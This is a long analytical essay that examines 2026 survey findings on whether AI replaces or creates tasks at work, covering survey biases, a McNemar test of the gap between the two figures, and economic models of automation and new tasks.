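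Suppose an employer installs an AI system that matches invoices to orders overnight, and the accounts clerk who used to do this notices only that fewer invoices arrive. Ipsos would ask the clerk about changes at work only if the clerk had used an AI service that week. If the clerk had asked ChatGPT for a recipe, Ipsos would ask both questions, and the clerk would probably say no to both. Even a clerk who knew about the system might not think of it as an AI service, because the opening question listed mostly chatbots and assistants.

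Suppose a translator loses her job when her agency switches to machine translation. Ipsos would not ask her either question while she is unemployed. If she then finds work at a hotel and uses AI, Ipsos would ask about "your job", which now means the hotel job, and she could truthfully say no. A former colleague who stayed at the agency and now corrects machine translations could say yes. The survey would then count the change in the colleague's job but miss the translator's job loss.

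*ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,250 employed Americans directly about job loss. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. That survey could include the translator once she works at the hotel, but not while she is unemployed. In a June poll for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, Ipsos (2026) also interviewed some people without jobs. They were more likely than people with jobs to feel that AI was already harming their line of work. This suggests that surveys of employed people leave out some of those with the worst experiences, though it does not show that the people without jobs lost their jobs because of AI.

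### How much work a yes represents

A yes to the task replacement question could mean that AI drafts one email a week or that it does most of the job. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and 20 of them say AI now does part of their job. If each of the 20 used to spend one hour a week on that part, AI has taken over 20 of 4,000 hours, or 0.5%. If each used to spend ten hours on it, the share is 5%. Other surveys have included a question about how many hours AI saves workers, but the March survey did not.

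Ipsos also did not ask how important the tasks were or what workers did with the time they saved. If the analyst's employer values her mainly for reading reports closely, AI has taken over the core of her job. Someone who no longer has to write up meetings has probably lost only a chore. The analyst could use the time she saves to visit companies or to go home earlier.

The survey's best evidence on the amount of work is how heavily people used AI. On the day they used it most, 62% of AI users did only one or two quick tasks with it, 32% used it multiple times, and 6% used it heavily. The 62% covers all 1,032 AI users, including the 313 without a job, although McCann writes that most employees did only one or two tasks with AI even on their busiest day.

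The published numbers still give a rough minimum for workers. The 62% represents about 640 people. Even if all 313 people without a job were among these light users, the other 327 or so would be employed, which is about 45% of employed AI users.

The 6% is about 62 people. Even if all of them had jobs and reported task replacement, they would account for fewer than half of the roughly 144 yes answers. So most people who said AI now does part of their job had not used it heavily on any day that week.

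This suggests that AI had often taken over only a small part of the job, but light use can save a lot of work. The analyst could get all 40 summaries with a single request and save several days of reading. She might also do this only once a quarter, in a week the survey did not cover.

### Yes-saying and carelessness

Some people tend to answer yes whatever the question. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured this by showing people either a claim about political news or its opposite, chosen at random. Without yes-saying, the share who accept a claim should match the share who reject its opposite. The share who accepted was about 5 points higher in a higher-quality online panel and 10 to 15 points higher on a lower-quality platform.

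Yes-saying would raise both the 20% and the 15%, and the same number of extra yes answers would distort the 15% more because it is smaller. In the better panel, yes-saying was strongest when people could also choose "not sure", as they could in the March survey. But Cruz and colleagues did not test KnowledgePanel, and people know more about their own jobs than about obscure political claims, so the effect in March may have been smaller than 5 points.

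Pew Research Center recommends letting people choose between two opposing statements instead of asking whether they agree with one. For the task replacement question, the choices could have been "AI now does part of my job that I used to do" and "I still do every part of my job myself".

Other mistaken answers come from people who do not read the questions. In a later analysis of how many people use Claude, Epoch AI confirmed that "Clarity AI" was fictitious and excluded 25 people from its first survey wave, almost certainly the March survey, for selecting it or reporting a subscription to it. If all 25 were employed AI users who said yes to the task replacement question, removing them would lower the share answering yes from 20% to about 17%. The effect is probably much smaller, because some may have had no job, not used AI that week, or answered no.

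People can also give a false no to finish a survey sooner. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* compared answers from a telephone survey with administrative records and found strong evidence that respondents learn to say no when a yes brings more questions. It found less evidence that respondents tend to say yes regardless of the question. In the March survey, a yes to either job question did not bring more questions, but respondents could not know this in advance, and selecting a service such as Gemini at the start had brought an extra question. This habit would lower both figures, though probably only slightly.

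### Question order

The task replacement question comes first in the published questionnaire, and Ipsos does not mention changing the order for some respondents. Answering the replacement question first could therefore have influenced how people answered the task creation question.

Pew Research Center gives examples of such effects in both directions. In 2003, 45% of respondents favored legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the rights of married couples if they had just answered a question about same-sex marriage, compared with 37% of those who had not. In 2008, 81% said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama if they had first been asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans, compared with 66% of those who had not.

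In the March survey, the analyst might have said no to the task creation question because she felt she had already described how AI changed her job. Answers like hers would make the 15% too low. Other people who had just said yes to the first question might have said yes again to be consistent, which would make the 15% too high.

The order of the questions may have had no effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity in different orders and found no evidence that the order changed the answers. Neither example shows whether order mattered in the March survey, but Ipsos could have tested this by reversing the order for a random half of the respondents.

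### Giving AI the wrong credit

Workers often cannot tell whether AI caused a change in their job. Dixon makes this point about his own survey, and it applies to both March questions. The clerk with the invoices did not notice that AI had taken over a task, and mistakes like this lower the 20% figure. Another clerk might hear a manager call ordinary scheduling software AI and wrongly say yes, which would raise the figure.

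People answering the task creation question may credit AI for tasks they would have taken on anyway. The marketer, for example, might have learned to code in an evening course if AI services had not existed. Other workers may not realize that AI in their office software made a new task possible. The first mistake raises the 15% and the second lowers it, and the survey provides no way to tell which is more common.

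### Forgetting and reluctance

People may not want to say that AI does their work, or they may forget. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied whether people who take paid online surveys and studies admit to using AI for them. They asked about 500 people directly, and 11% said they had used AI this way at least once.

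About 2,000 others took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers by asking people only how many statements on a list are true of them. Some lists included a statement about using AI to help complete a study. Comparing the average counts for lists with and without this statement gave an estimate of 14%. The gap between 11% and 14% could be due to chance, so there was no clear evidence that people were hiding their AI use.

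Yet when Sehgal and colleagues examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other participants, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, they found that 68% had used it for a study at least once. About 63% of the people in the survey also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of them had used it for a study, that would be 43% of the survey sample, three times the share in the list experiment. Forgetting could explain part of this difference, because AI had helped with only 1% of the studies that the 408 people completed. Errors by the software that classified their chats may also explain some of it, since each person had completed about 1,750 studies on average and even rare errors could add up. Workers who only occasionally let AI do a small part of their job may forget it too, which would lower both March figures.

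Reluctance would mainly lower the 20%, because saying that AI does part of your job can feel like admitting that your employer could manage without you. Using AI for new tasks makes a worker look capable, so some people might exaggerate it and raise the 15%. According to Pew Research Center, people are less likely to give answers that make them look good when they fill out a survey themselves than when they speak to an interviewer. KnowledgePanel members answer online, and the mild phrase "does for you" may also have made it easier to say yes. However, the study of online participants was about using AI in surveys, and people may be more sensitive about AI doing their regular job.

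### What more detailed questions could add

Falkman Olsson of Epoch AI has said that changes in people's work need more detailed study. For the four invented workers, that would mean asking which task changed, who did it before and how long it took. A paper for ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, recommends asking about specific activities instead of AI in general. It also recommends cognitive testing, in which researchers check how people understand a question before using it in a survey. Such a test could have shown whether the analyst and her colleague interpret "parts of your job" the same way. In July, Epoch AI asked about ten specific tasks, but only about work that people had previously given to a coworker or contractor.

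## Whether replacement was more common than creation

More employed AI users reported task replacement than task creation. The gap is probably not due to chance, but it is small, and enough people answered "not sure" that task creation could actually have been more common. Some news articles presented the gap as a sign of how AI will change the labor market.

Ipsos published the full answers of the 719 employed AI users. The numbers of people in the table are approximate.

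| Answer | Task replacement | Task creation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% (about 144 people) | 15% (about 108 people) |
| No | 74% (about 532 people) | 79% (about 568 people) |
| Not sure | 6% (about 43 people) | 6% (about 43 people) |

The same people answered both questions, so adding 20% and 15% would count some of them twice. Subtracting one from the other would also be misleading, because the result looks like a net loss of tasks for 5% of workers.

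Suppose that out of 100 workers, 8 say yes to both questions, 12 only to the task replacement question and 7 only to the task creation question. The survey would then report 20% for replacement and 15% for creation, as it did in March. Adding those figures gives 35, but only 27 workers have seen some change, because the sum counts the 8 who said yes to both questions twice. Subtracting them gives 5, but 12 workers have had tasks replaced without starting new ones. The subtraction also cancels out the 8 who said yes to both, although some of them may have handed over much more work than they took on.

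### How many people said yes to both

According to Epoch AI, among the 373 work users, most of the 27% who reported task replacement had not taken on new tasks because of AI, and nearly half of the 21% who reported task creation had not had any existing tasks automated. The two percentages alone are not enough to calculate how many people said yes to both questions.

"Most" of the 27% said yes to only one question. That is more than 13.5% of work users, so fewer than 13.5% can have said yes to both. "Nearly half" of the 21% also said yes to only one. That is a little under 10.5% of work users, so a little more than 10.5% must have said yes to both. The overlap is therefore roughly 11% to 13% of work users. The table uses 12%, with the possible range in parentheses.

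| Work users | Reported task creation | Did not report task creation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported task replacement | 12% (11% to 13%) | 15% (14% to 16%) | 27% |
| Did not report task replacement | 9% (8% to 10%) | 64% (63% to 65%) | 73% |
| Total | 21% | 79% | 100% |

Between 35% and 37% of work users reported task replacement, task creation or both. The 64% who reported neither include people who were not sure.

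Many of the work users who reported task creation also reported task replacement. The share reporting both was about twice the roughly 6% expected if the two answers were unrelated (27% of 21%). About 44% of those who reported replacement also reported creation, compared with about 12% of those who did not. People who use AI a lot at work may run into both kinds of change, or people may fill the time AI saves them with new tasks. Some respondents may also have simply repeated their first answer.

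The overlap is less certain among all 719 employed AI users. Between 6% and 11% said yes to both questions, and 24% to 29% said yes to at least one. About 41 to 48 work users said yes to both, which is at least 6% of the 719. About 30 or more work users reported only task creation, so at most 78 of the 108 people who reported task creation, or 11% of the 719, could also have reported task replacement.

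### Testing the gap

A quick way to compare two percentages is to check whether their margins of error overlap. With the 2.5-point margin given in the story on NBC News Clone, task replacement would be between 17.5% and 22.5% and task creation between 12.5% and 17.5%, so the ranges would meet at 17.5%. For work users, the 95% intervals overlap by almost three points.

This comparison overstates the uncertainty in the gap, because it treats the two figures as if they came from separate groups of people. If Ipsos happened to interview too many enthusiastic AI users, both percentages would be too high, but the difference between them might be about right.

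McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is designed for two yes-or-no answers from the same people. It ignores everyone who gave the same answer twice, because they contribute nothing to the gap, and looks only at those who said yes to one question and not to the other. If task replacement and task creation were equally common, these people should split about evenly between the two questions, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

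$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of people who reported only task replacement, and $c$ is the number who reported only task creation. If replacement and creation are equally common, $z$ will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time. Researchers commonly treat a $z$ this far from zero as a clear difference.

With an overlap of 12%, about 56 work users reported only task replacement and about 34 reported only task creation:

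$$z = \frac{56 - 34}{\sqrt{56 + 34}} \approx 2.3$$

Ninety coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven only 2% or 3% of the time. $z$ is between 2.3 and 2.5 for any possible overlap.

For all 719 employed AI users, the difference between $b$ and $c$ is about 36 people. If 6% said yes to both questions, $b + c$ is about 165 and $z$ is 2.8. If 11% did, $b + c$ is about 93 and $z$ is 3.7. Even if nobody had said yes to both, which Epoch AI's report rules out, $z$ would be 2.3. The gap in this group is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

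The work users are part of the 719, so the two results are not independent. Because of rounding, the 5-point gap could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points. At 4 points, with an overlap of 6%, $z$ would still be about 2.2. The 6-point gap among work users could likewise be as small as 5 points, which would put $z$ at about 2.0, at the threshold.

These calculations treat the respondents as a simple random sample. The weights would lower each $z$ by about 1% if the whole survey's small design effect also applies to these groups. Epoch AI offers the individual answers and weights for download, so researchers can run an exact test instead.

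The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. With an overlap of 6%, the 95% interval for the gap among employed AI users runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. At the lower end, for about every 67 employed AI users who answered both questions, one more would report task replacement than task creation.

Some of the survey's other problems barely affect this comparison. Careless respondents who say yes to everything raise both percentages equally, so the gap stays the same. Leaving out workers who had not used AI that week does not affect the test either if they would have said no to both questions, because the formula excludes people who answered no twice. Headlines that omit this restriction therefore misstate how many workers AI has affected, but not which of the two changes more of them reported.

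### People who were not sure

McNemar's test counts "not sure" as not reporting a change. Some people who gave that answer may have had a task replaced or started a new one without being certain that AI was the reason. About 43 people were unsure on each question, which is more than the gap of about 36 people between the two questions.

The table shows what the 20% and 15% would become if each unsure person had given a definite answer.

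| What the unsure people would have answered | Task replacement | Task creation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to both questions | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Half yes and half no on each question | 23% | 18% | 5 points |
| Yes on replacement, no on creation | 26% | 15% | 11 points |
| No on replacement, yes on creation | 20% | 21% | −1 point |

In the last row, task creation is slightly more common than task replacement, but this is an extreme case. For the two to be equally common, the share of unsure respondents whose true answer was yes would have to be about 83 percentage points higher for task creation than for task replacement. This would be the case if, for example, 90% of those unsure about new tasks had started some, while only 7% of those unsure about replaced tasks had had any replaced.

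A smaller imbalance could still make the gap too small to distinguish from chance. If half of the people unsure about task creation and a quarter of those unsure about task replacement should have said yes, the figures would be 18% for creation and 21.5% for replacement. That 3.5-point gap is near the limit of what a survey of 719 people can detect. There is some reason to expect an imbalance in this direction, because the task creation question also requires people to imagine their work without AI. Someone who has started a new task but can't tell whether it would have happened anyway might well choose "not sure".

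Among work users, fewer people may have been unsure. *Has AI Started Doing Part of Your Job Yet?*, a summary of the results by the radio station 106.3 The Fox, says that 27% reported replaced tasks and 68% did not, which leaves about 5% who were unsure or did not answer. If the same share was unsure about task creation and all of them should have said yes, task creation would rise from 21% to 26%, one point below task replacement, and rounding could easily account for that difference.

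### The claim that replacement is outpacing augmentation

Nicholas Miailhe, an AI policy expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (an initiative of 46 countries and the European Union), saw the labor market being restructured. He told NBC News that "replacement seems to be outpacing augmentation" and that governments probably have less time than most of them realize to shape how AI changes work.

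Wilkins repeated the quotation and drew the same conclusion. HRreview's heading, "Automation outpacing new task creation", at least describes the second question correctly, since the survey did not measure augmentation in the ordinary sense.

All three versions use the word "outpacing", which compares speeds. A single survey can only show how many people had experienced each change by March 2026, so it can't show which grew faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year earlier 18% of employed AI users would have reported task replacement and 5% task creation. Task creation would then have grown by 10 percentage points and task replacement by only 2, so creation would be outpacing replacement even though replacement was still more common in March. If the earlier figures had instead been 8% and 13%, replacement would have grown by 12 points and creation by 2, and Miailhe would be right.

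Measuring speed requires asking the same questions at least twice. In its July survey, Epoch AI asked about work that people used to give to others, so that survey does not provide a second measurement. Epoch AI plans to repeat the same core questions in every wave of the monthly tracker it began in October. If those include the two job questions, the tracker could reveal a trend. Epoch AI also warns that wording changes since March may affect how people report their AI use, so the safest comparison would still be between waves of the tracker.

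Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August 2026. More frequent use could increase both task replacement and task creation, so this rise does not show which is growing faster. The figures also include people without jobs and people who use AI only in their private lives.

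The survey also counted people, but Miailhe's claim is about the amount of work. If 20 workers each hand one task to AI and 15 workers each start three new ones, replacement affects more people, but there are 45 new tasks and only 20 replaced ones. AI could equally remove more work than it adds, if each of the 20 hands over most of a job and each of the 15 makes an occasional chart. Without the number of tasks or the hours they took, the survey cannot show whether AI removed more work from these jobs than it added.

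Even comparing the number of workers who said yes to each question is uneven. A worker could report task replacement if AI drafted one weekly email, but could report task creation only if they had started something new and believed AI was the reason. The gap might have been different if the two questions had more similar thresholds.

### What remains of Miailhe's point

By March 2026, among employed Americans who had used AI that week, more said AI had taken over part of their job than said it had led them to new tasks. Among those who used AI for work, about 15% reported only replaced tasks and about 9% reported only new ones. The gap is larger than chance would normally produce, but it depends on how the unsure respondents would have answered.

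Including the people missing from the survey may strengthen the claim that replacement was more common than creation. Workers who had not used AI could still have lost tasks to their employer's software, but they are less likely to have started new ones with AI's help. The 20% also excludes anyone who was unemployed because AI had taken over their whole job.

Miailhe's call for attention also does not depend on which figure is higher. About a quarter of employed AI users reported at least one of the two changes, and near-daily use more than doubled by August. Governments therefore have good reason to start now to track how tasks change, even though the March survey cannot show how long they have to respond.

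## What automation, augmentation and new tasks mean in economics

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model in which automation lowers workers' share of income and new tasks raise it. The two March percentages, 20% for automation and 15% for new tasks, cannot be put directly into this model, because it is about the value of tasks and Ipsos counted people. But the model helps explain why the same 20% could accompany higher or lower pay and more or fewer jobs.

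### A line of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo model an economy's output as the result of many tasks, arranged on a line from $N-1$ to $N$. People have a greater advantage over machines in tasks further along the line. Machines do the tasks up to a point $I$, and people do the rest.

The line always has a length of 1, so any stretch of it is also a share of all tasks. In the simplest version of the model, the economy spends the same amount on each task. Workers then earn a share of total income equal to the length of their part of the line:

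$$s_L = N - I$$

Here $s_L$ is labor's share of income. The rest goes to the owners of the machines.

Suppose $N$ is 1 and $I$ is 0.40, so labor's share is 0.60. If machines take over another 0.02 of the tasks, $I$ rises to 0.42 and labor's share falls to 0.58. If new tasks then add 0.015 at the upper end, $N$ rises to 1.015. The oldest tasks, which machines did, drop out of use, so the line now runs from 0.015 to 1.015. Labor's share is now 1.015 − 0.42 = 0.595, half a percentage point less than at the start.

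Half a point is a large change for a single year. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that labor's share of US national income fell from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016. In the simplest version of the model, this means automation exceeded new tasks by 0.06 over 35 years, or less than 0.002 a year.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

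The fall from 0.60 to 0.58 in the example is the *displacement effect*: machines do tasks that people used to do, so less of each dollar of income goes to workers. Whether workers also earn less in dollars depends on how much the economy produces:

$$w = \frac{s_L \times Y}{L}$$

Here $w$ is average pay, $Y$ is total income and $L$ is the number of workers. Automation lowers $s_L$, but it also raises $Y$ by making production cheaper, which is called the *productivity effect*. In the example, output per worker has to rise by about 3.4% to make up for the drop in $s_L$ from 0.60 to 0.58.

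The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper machines are than workers. If the number of workers and machines stays the same, output rises by roughly the share of tasks automated multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of human to machine cost. If machines do 2% of tasks at half the cost of human workers, output rises by about 0.02 × ln 2, or 1.4%, and average pay falls by about 2%. At a tenth of the cost, output rises by about 4.6% and average pay rises by about 1%. Automation is therefore worst for average pay when machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace.

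New tasks bring people back into production, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. Adding the 0.015 of new tasks raises labor's share to 0.595, so output per worker has to rise by only 0.8% to keep average pay the same.

Reinstatement has been large in the past. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has used since 1930 to classify occupations. They estimate that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940, such as wind turbine technician or mental health counselor. The figure is approximate because the Bureau does not publish how many people have each title, so the researchers assumed, for example, that if a third of an occupation's titles were new, a third of its workers had them.

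Acemoglu and colleagues consider new tasks by far the biggest reason two centuries of automation have not pushed labor's share of income toward zero. In the United States, that share even rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century.

### Why automation can raise employment

The simplest model keeps the number of workers fixed, but a firm that automates a task may hire more people. Suppose a research firm sells 100 reports a year and each takes 10 hours of work, or 1,000 hours in total. An AI service then takes over 2 of the 10 hours, and the firm lowers its price. If it still sells 100 reports, it needs only 800 hours of work. If it sells 125, it needs 1,000 hours again, and if it sells 140, it needs 1,120 and has to hire. In all three cases, its analysts could truthfully report that AI had replaced a task they used to do.

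Automation can also create jobs in the next stage of production. In the Industrial Revolution, spinning machines made yarn cheaper, so the textile industry needed more weavers to turn it into cloth. But according to Acemoglu and colleagues, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, when factories displaced them too.

Employment growth in the automated occupation itself seems to be the exception. Autor and colleagues found that from 1940 to 2018, employment tended to shrink in occupations more exposed to automation. To check that the technology was the cause, they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict which occupations would be more exposed, and got the same result. They compared occupations with each other, so their finding does not show that automation reduced total employment.

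### Why 20% and 15% are not changes in I and N

Putting the March percentages into the model would raise $I$ by 0.20 and $N$ by 0.15. Labor's share would then fall from 0.60 to 0.55, almost as much as it fell in the United States between 1981 and 2016, but nothing in the survey supports a change that large.

The survey percentages are shares of people, while $I$ and $N$ measure tasks by how much the economy spends on them. In the earlier example of 100 workers, the tasks that 20 of them handed to AI made up either 0.5% or 5% of all working hours. If labor did 0.60 of all tasks and every hour were worth the same, $I$ would rise by 0.003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. In the model, however, an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of filing.

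The 15% is also an imperfect measure of growth in $N$, which rises only if a task is new to the whole economy, because Ipsos asked whether the task was new to the respondent. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pulse oximeter, a device that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood. Before it existed, someone drew blood, a laboratory technician analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can take the reading alone. If asked about the device in the words of the March survey, the medical technician could say that it had led to a new task at work, even though the task is an old one that other hospital staff used to do.

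The marketer who started writing code for web pages is in the same position as the technician. His yes counts toward the 15%, but $N$ does not change because the company's developer used to write that code. The survey does not show how many of the roughly 108 people who reported task creation were like him.

The survey can also miss tasks that really are new. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that industrialization created skilled work in designing, installing and maintaining machines. AI may likewise create work for people who install cooling systems in data centers. Ipsos would not ask these workers about their jobs unless they had used an AI service that week, and even then they might not report a new task, because they do not need an AI service to install a pump.

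### Three meanings of augmentation

Automation has a fairly stable meaning in this research, but researchers use "augmentation" in at least three ways.

For Epoch AI, augmentation means that a worker has started new tasks because of AI. Researchers who study chatbot conversations usually use the word to mean that AI helps with a task the person still does. Bick and colleagues also measure this kind of help, by asking workers which of their regular tasks they use AI for, but call it adoption. The secretary who writes letters faster with AI's suggestions is augmented in this second sense but not in Epoch AI's.

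Autor and colleagues use "augmentation" for inventions that improve what an occupation produces, or make it more varied or useful, and so may increase demand for its workers. They use "automation" for inventions that substitute for the work that goes into the product.

To distinguish augmentation from automation, they compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which indicate what it produces, and with the description of its tasks. Patents worded similarly to the job titles counted as augmentation, and those similar to the task description counted as automation. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for an occupation that includes nail technicians. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers, because people could wash the coat themselves.

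Occupations exposed to augmentation are often exposed to automation too. From 1980 to 2018, the correlation between the two kinds of exposure was 0.74, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. This may be partly because the two are hard to tell apart from text. But occupations with 10% more exposure to augmentation gained new job titles about 1.8% faster over a decade, while exposure to automation made no clear difference. Employment rose with exposure to augmentation and fell with exposure to automation.

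The marketer's web pages show how much the label depends on the definition.

| Meaning of augmentation | What decides it | The marketer's web pages |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks (Epoch AI) | Whether the worker has started a task because of AI | Augmentation, because he never wrote code before |
| Help within a task (studies of chat records) | Whether the person still does the task, with help from AI | Augmentation if he works on the code together with the AI, automation if he asks for a finished page and uses it unchanged |
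| Demand for an occupation's output (Autor and colleagues) | Whether the technology improves what the occupation produces or replaces the work that goes into it | Augmentation for marketers if it makes their campaigns better, automation for developers |

Autor and colleagues classified inventions, not how individuals use them, so the last row, the only one in which the developer appears, applies their idea only by analogy. They found the same pattern in real patents, where a method for storing confidential information counted as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for billing clerks.

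A high augmentation figure in another study therefore cannot confirm or contradict the 15% unless both studies define augmentation the same way. Only the third definition is directly linked to demand for workers, and the March survey did not measure it.

### Finer categories

More recent work divides technologies into more than two groups. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) analyzes four separately: automation, new tasks, technologies that make workers more productive at what they already do, and technologies that do the same for machines. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add a fifth group, expertise-leveling technologies such as the pulse oximeter, which let less specialized workers do what used to require a specialist.

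The examples in the table are theirs. The last column shows how a worker would probably answer the two March questions if an AI service had the same kind of effect on their job.

| Type of technology | Example | Labor's share of income | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | About the same | No to both |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | About the same | No to both |
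| Automation | A robot installs the cables | Falls | Yes to task replacement |
| New task-creating | Fiber optics require a new kind of installation work | Rises | Yes to task creation |
| Expertise-leveling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Could rise or fall | Yes to task creation from the technician |

The 15% combines the last two rows, which can have opposite effects on other workers. The survey does not cover the first two rows, although faster work on existing tasks may be the most familiar benefit of AI.

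Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and only technologies that create new tasks clearly meet this definition. They illustrate the definition with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One directs untrained people through every step of a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third prepares mechanics to work on spacecraft, where hardly anyone has the skills yet, so their gain harms almost no one else. A mechanic using the second or third tool could report task creation.

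Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that most real technologies mix several of these types. The economist Joshua Gans finds the idea of pro-worker AI too vague, and writes in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he doesn't know what it is and doubts that anyone does. Even in the spacecraft example, the first mechanics to retrain will eventually face competition from later ones. But Gans objects mainly to the label, and the distinction between a task that is new to one worker and a task that is new to everyone does not depend on it.

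### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Losing a task can raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on how hard the task was compared with the rest of the job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't. The hardest of these tasks therefore limits who can take the job.

If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify for this work, so pay rises and employment falls. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, people with less training can do what remains. More of them enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. These changes are relative to the average for all occupations.

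Computers had both effects on office work. Accounting clerks lost much of their basic bookkeeping and kept their problem-solving tasks. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled work, such as checking prices, and kept tasks such as counting and stocking goods. The table shows hourly wages, adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Wage in 1980 | Wage in 2018 |
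|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Wages rose 39% for the accounting clerks and fell 13% for the inventory clerks. Thompson told MIT Sloan that a job can become more or less common depending on the kind of automation that affects it.

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson also compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They rated the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its description are. Pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost easy tasks or gained expert ones. The reverse happened in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained easy ones.

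Autor and Thompson separated this from the effect of simply having more or fewer tasks. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank without a fall in pay. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have declined partly because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

If Ipsos had asked these clerks about computers in 1990, both groups could have reported task replacement, and the same is true of workers today. For the investment analyst whose AI service summarizes company reports, the outcome depends on what made her hard to replace. Losing the routine reading could make her more valuable if it was her judgment about which companies are unusual, but if it was her ability to understand a difficult report, her employer may now be able to hire someone with less training.

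Workers seem to notice this difference. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Word processors automated retyping, while AI could automate writing the story, which is what studios pay them for.

Expertise also affects what a new task is worth. Acemoglu and colleagues compare data scientists, whose job title dates from 2008 and whose median pay was $113,000 in 2024, with Amazon's warehouse pickers. Both jobs are arguably new, but almost anyone can learn the second one quickly, so it pays less. Autor, Chin and colleagues study the role of expertise in new occupations in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026). According to the Stone Center's 2026 summary of the same name, people in new kinds of work earn more because their skills are scarce, and the advantage shrinks as more people acquire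 them. That could happen quickly with an AI service that anyone can use. The marketer will probably not earn more for making a web page once all his colleagues can make one too.

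## Epoch's July 2026 survey of delegated tasks

In July 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked American workers whether AI was doing work that people used to hand to someone else, a change the March questions mostly didn't cover. One in five employed adults said this had happened with at least one of ten common tasks. The March figure was also one in five, but it was for a different group of people and a different kind of change.

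Ipsos conducted the interviews from July 10 to 19. It screened 1,747 members of KnowledgePanel and kept the 1,106 who had a job. Quality checks reduced the sample to 1,103. Epoch AI published the results on August 6. The Ipsos release that day calls the survey the "August 2026 poll", so it is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's August figures for all adults.

### How the survey measured delegation

Epoch AI took the ten tasks from the O*NET database, choosing ones that many people do and that reflect common knowledge work, which is mainly handling information. They include analyzing data, reading work documents, maintaining records and designing computer systems or software. The base also includes workers who may do few of the ten, such as roofers.

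For each task, Epoch AI asked whether workers used AI for it, how much of it AI performed, whether AI had saved them time and how heavily they edited the output. The "one in five" comes from a separate question, in which Epoch AI asked workers whether AI now handles all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Anyone who said yes for at least one task counts once toward the 20%, even if they said yes for several.

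The 20% corresponds to about 221 of the 1,103 remaining respondents. The Wilson formula gives a 90% interval of about 18% to 22%.

The table shows the four tasks for which Epoch AI's report gives separate figures. The two columns have different bases.

| Task | AI use among workers who do the task | Employed adults who say AI now does such work that they or their team used to delegate |
|---|---|---|
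| Designing computer systems or software | 57% | 5.3% or less |
| Analyzing data | 46% | 7.1% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | 5.7% |
| Maintaining records | 25% | 5.3% |

Workers use AI least for maintaining records, yet record-keeping ranks third among delegated tasks. One likely reason is that far more people keep records than design software, so more workers overall can answer yes even if a smaller share of those who keep records use AI for it. Offices may also be more used to giving record-keeping to someone else.

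AI does most or all of the task for fewer than 7% of the workers who analyze data, but 7.1% of all employed adults said that AI had taken over data analysis that they or their team used to delegate. These results seem to conflict, but they can both be true if people were thinking of different amounts of work. For example, a sales manager who used to pay a consultant for a quarterly forecast might now get it from AI and still do the rest of her analysis herself.

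Asking about ten tasks also gives people more chances to say yes by mistake. If workers wrongly said yes 1% of the time, and their mistakes on different tasks were unrelated, about 10% of those asked about all ten tasks would wrongly say yes at least once. The same careless people probably make several mistakes each, which would lower that share. But the list leaves out tasks that are not typical knowledge work, such as caring for patients, so a longer list could have produced a figure above 20%.

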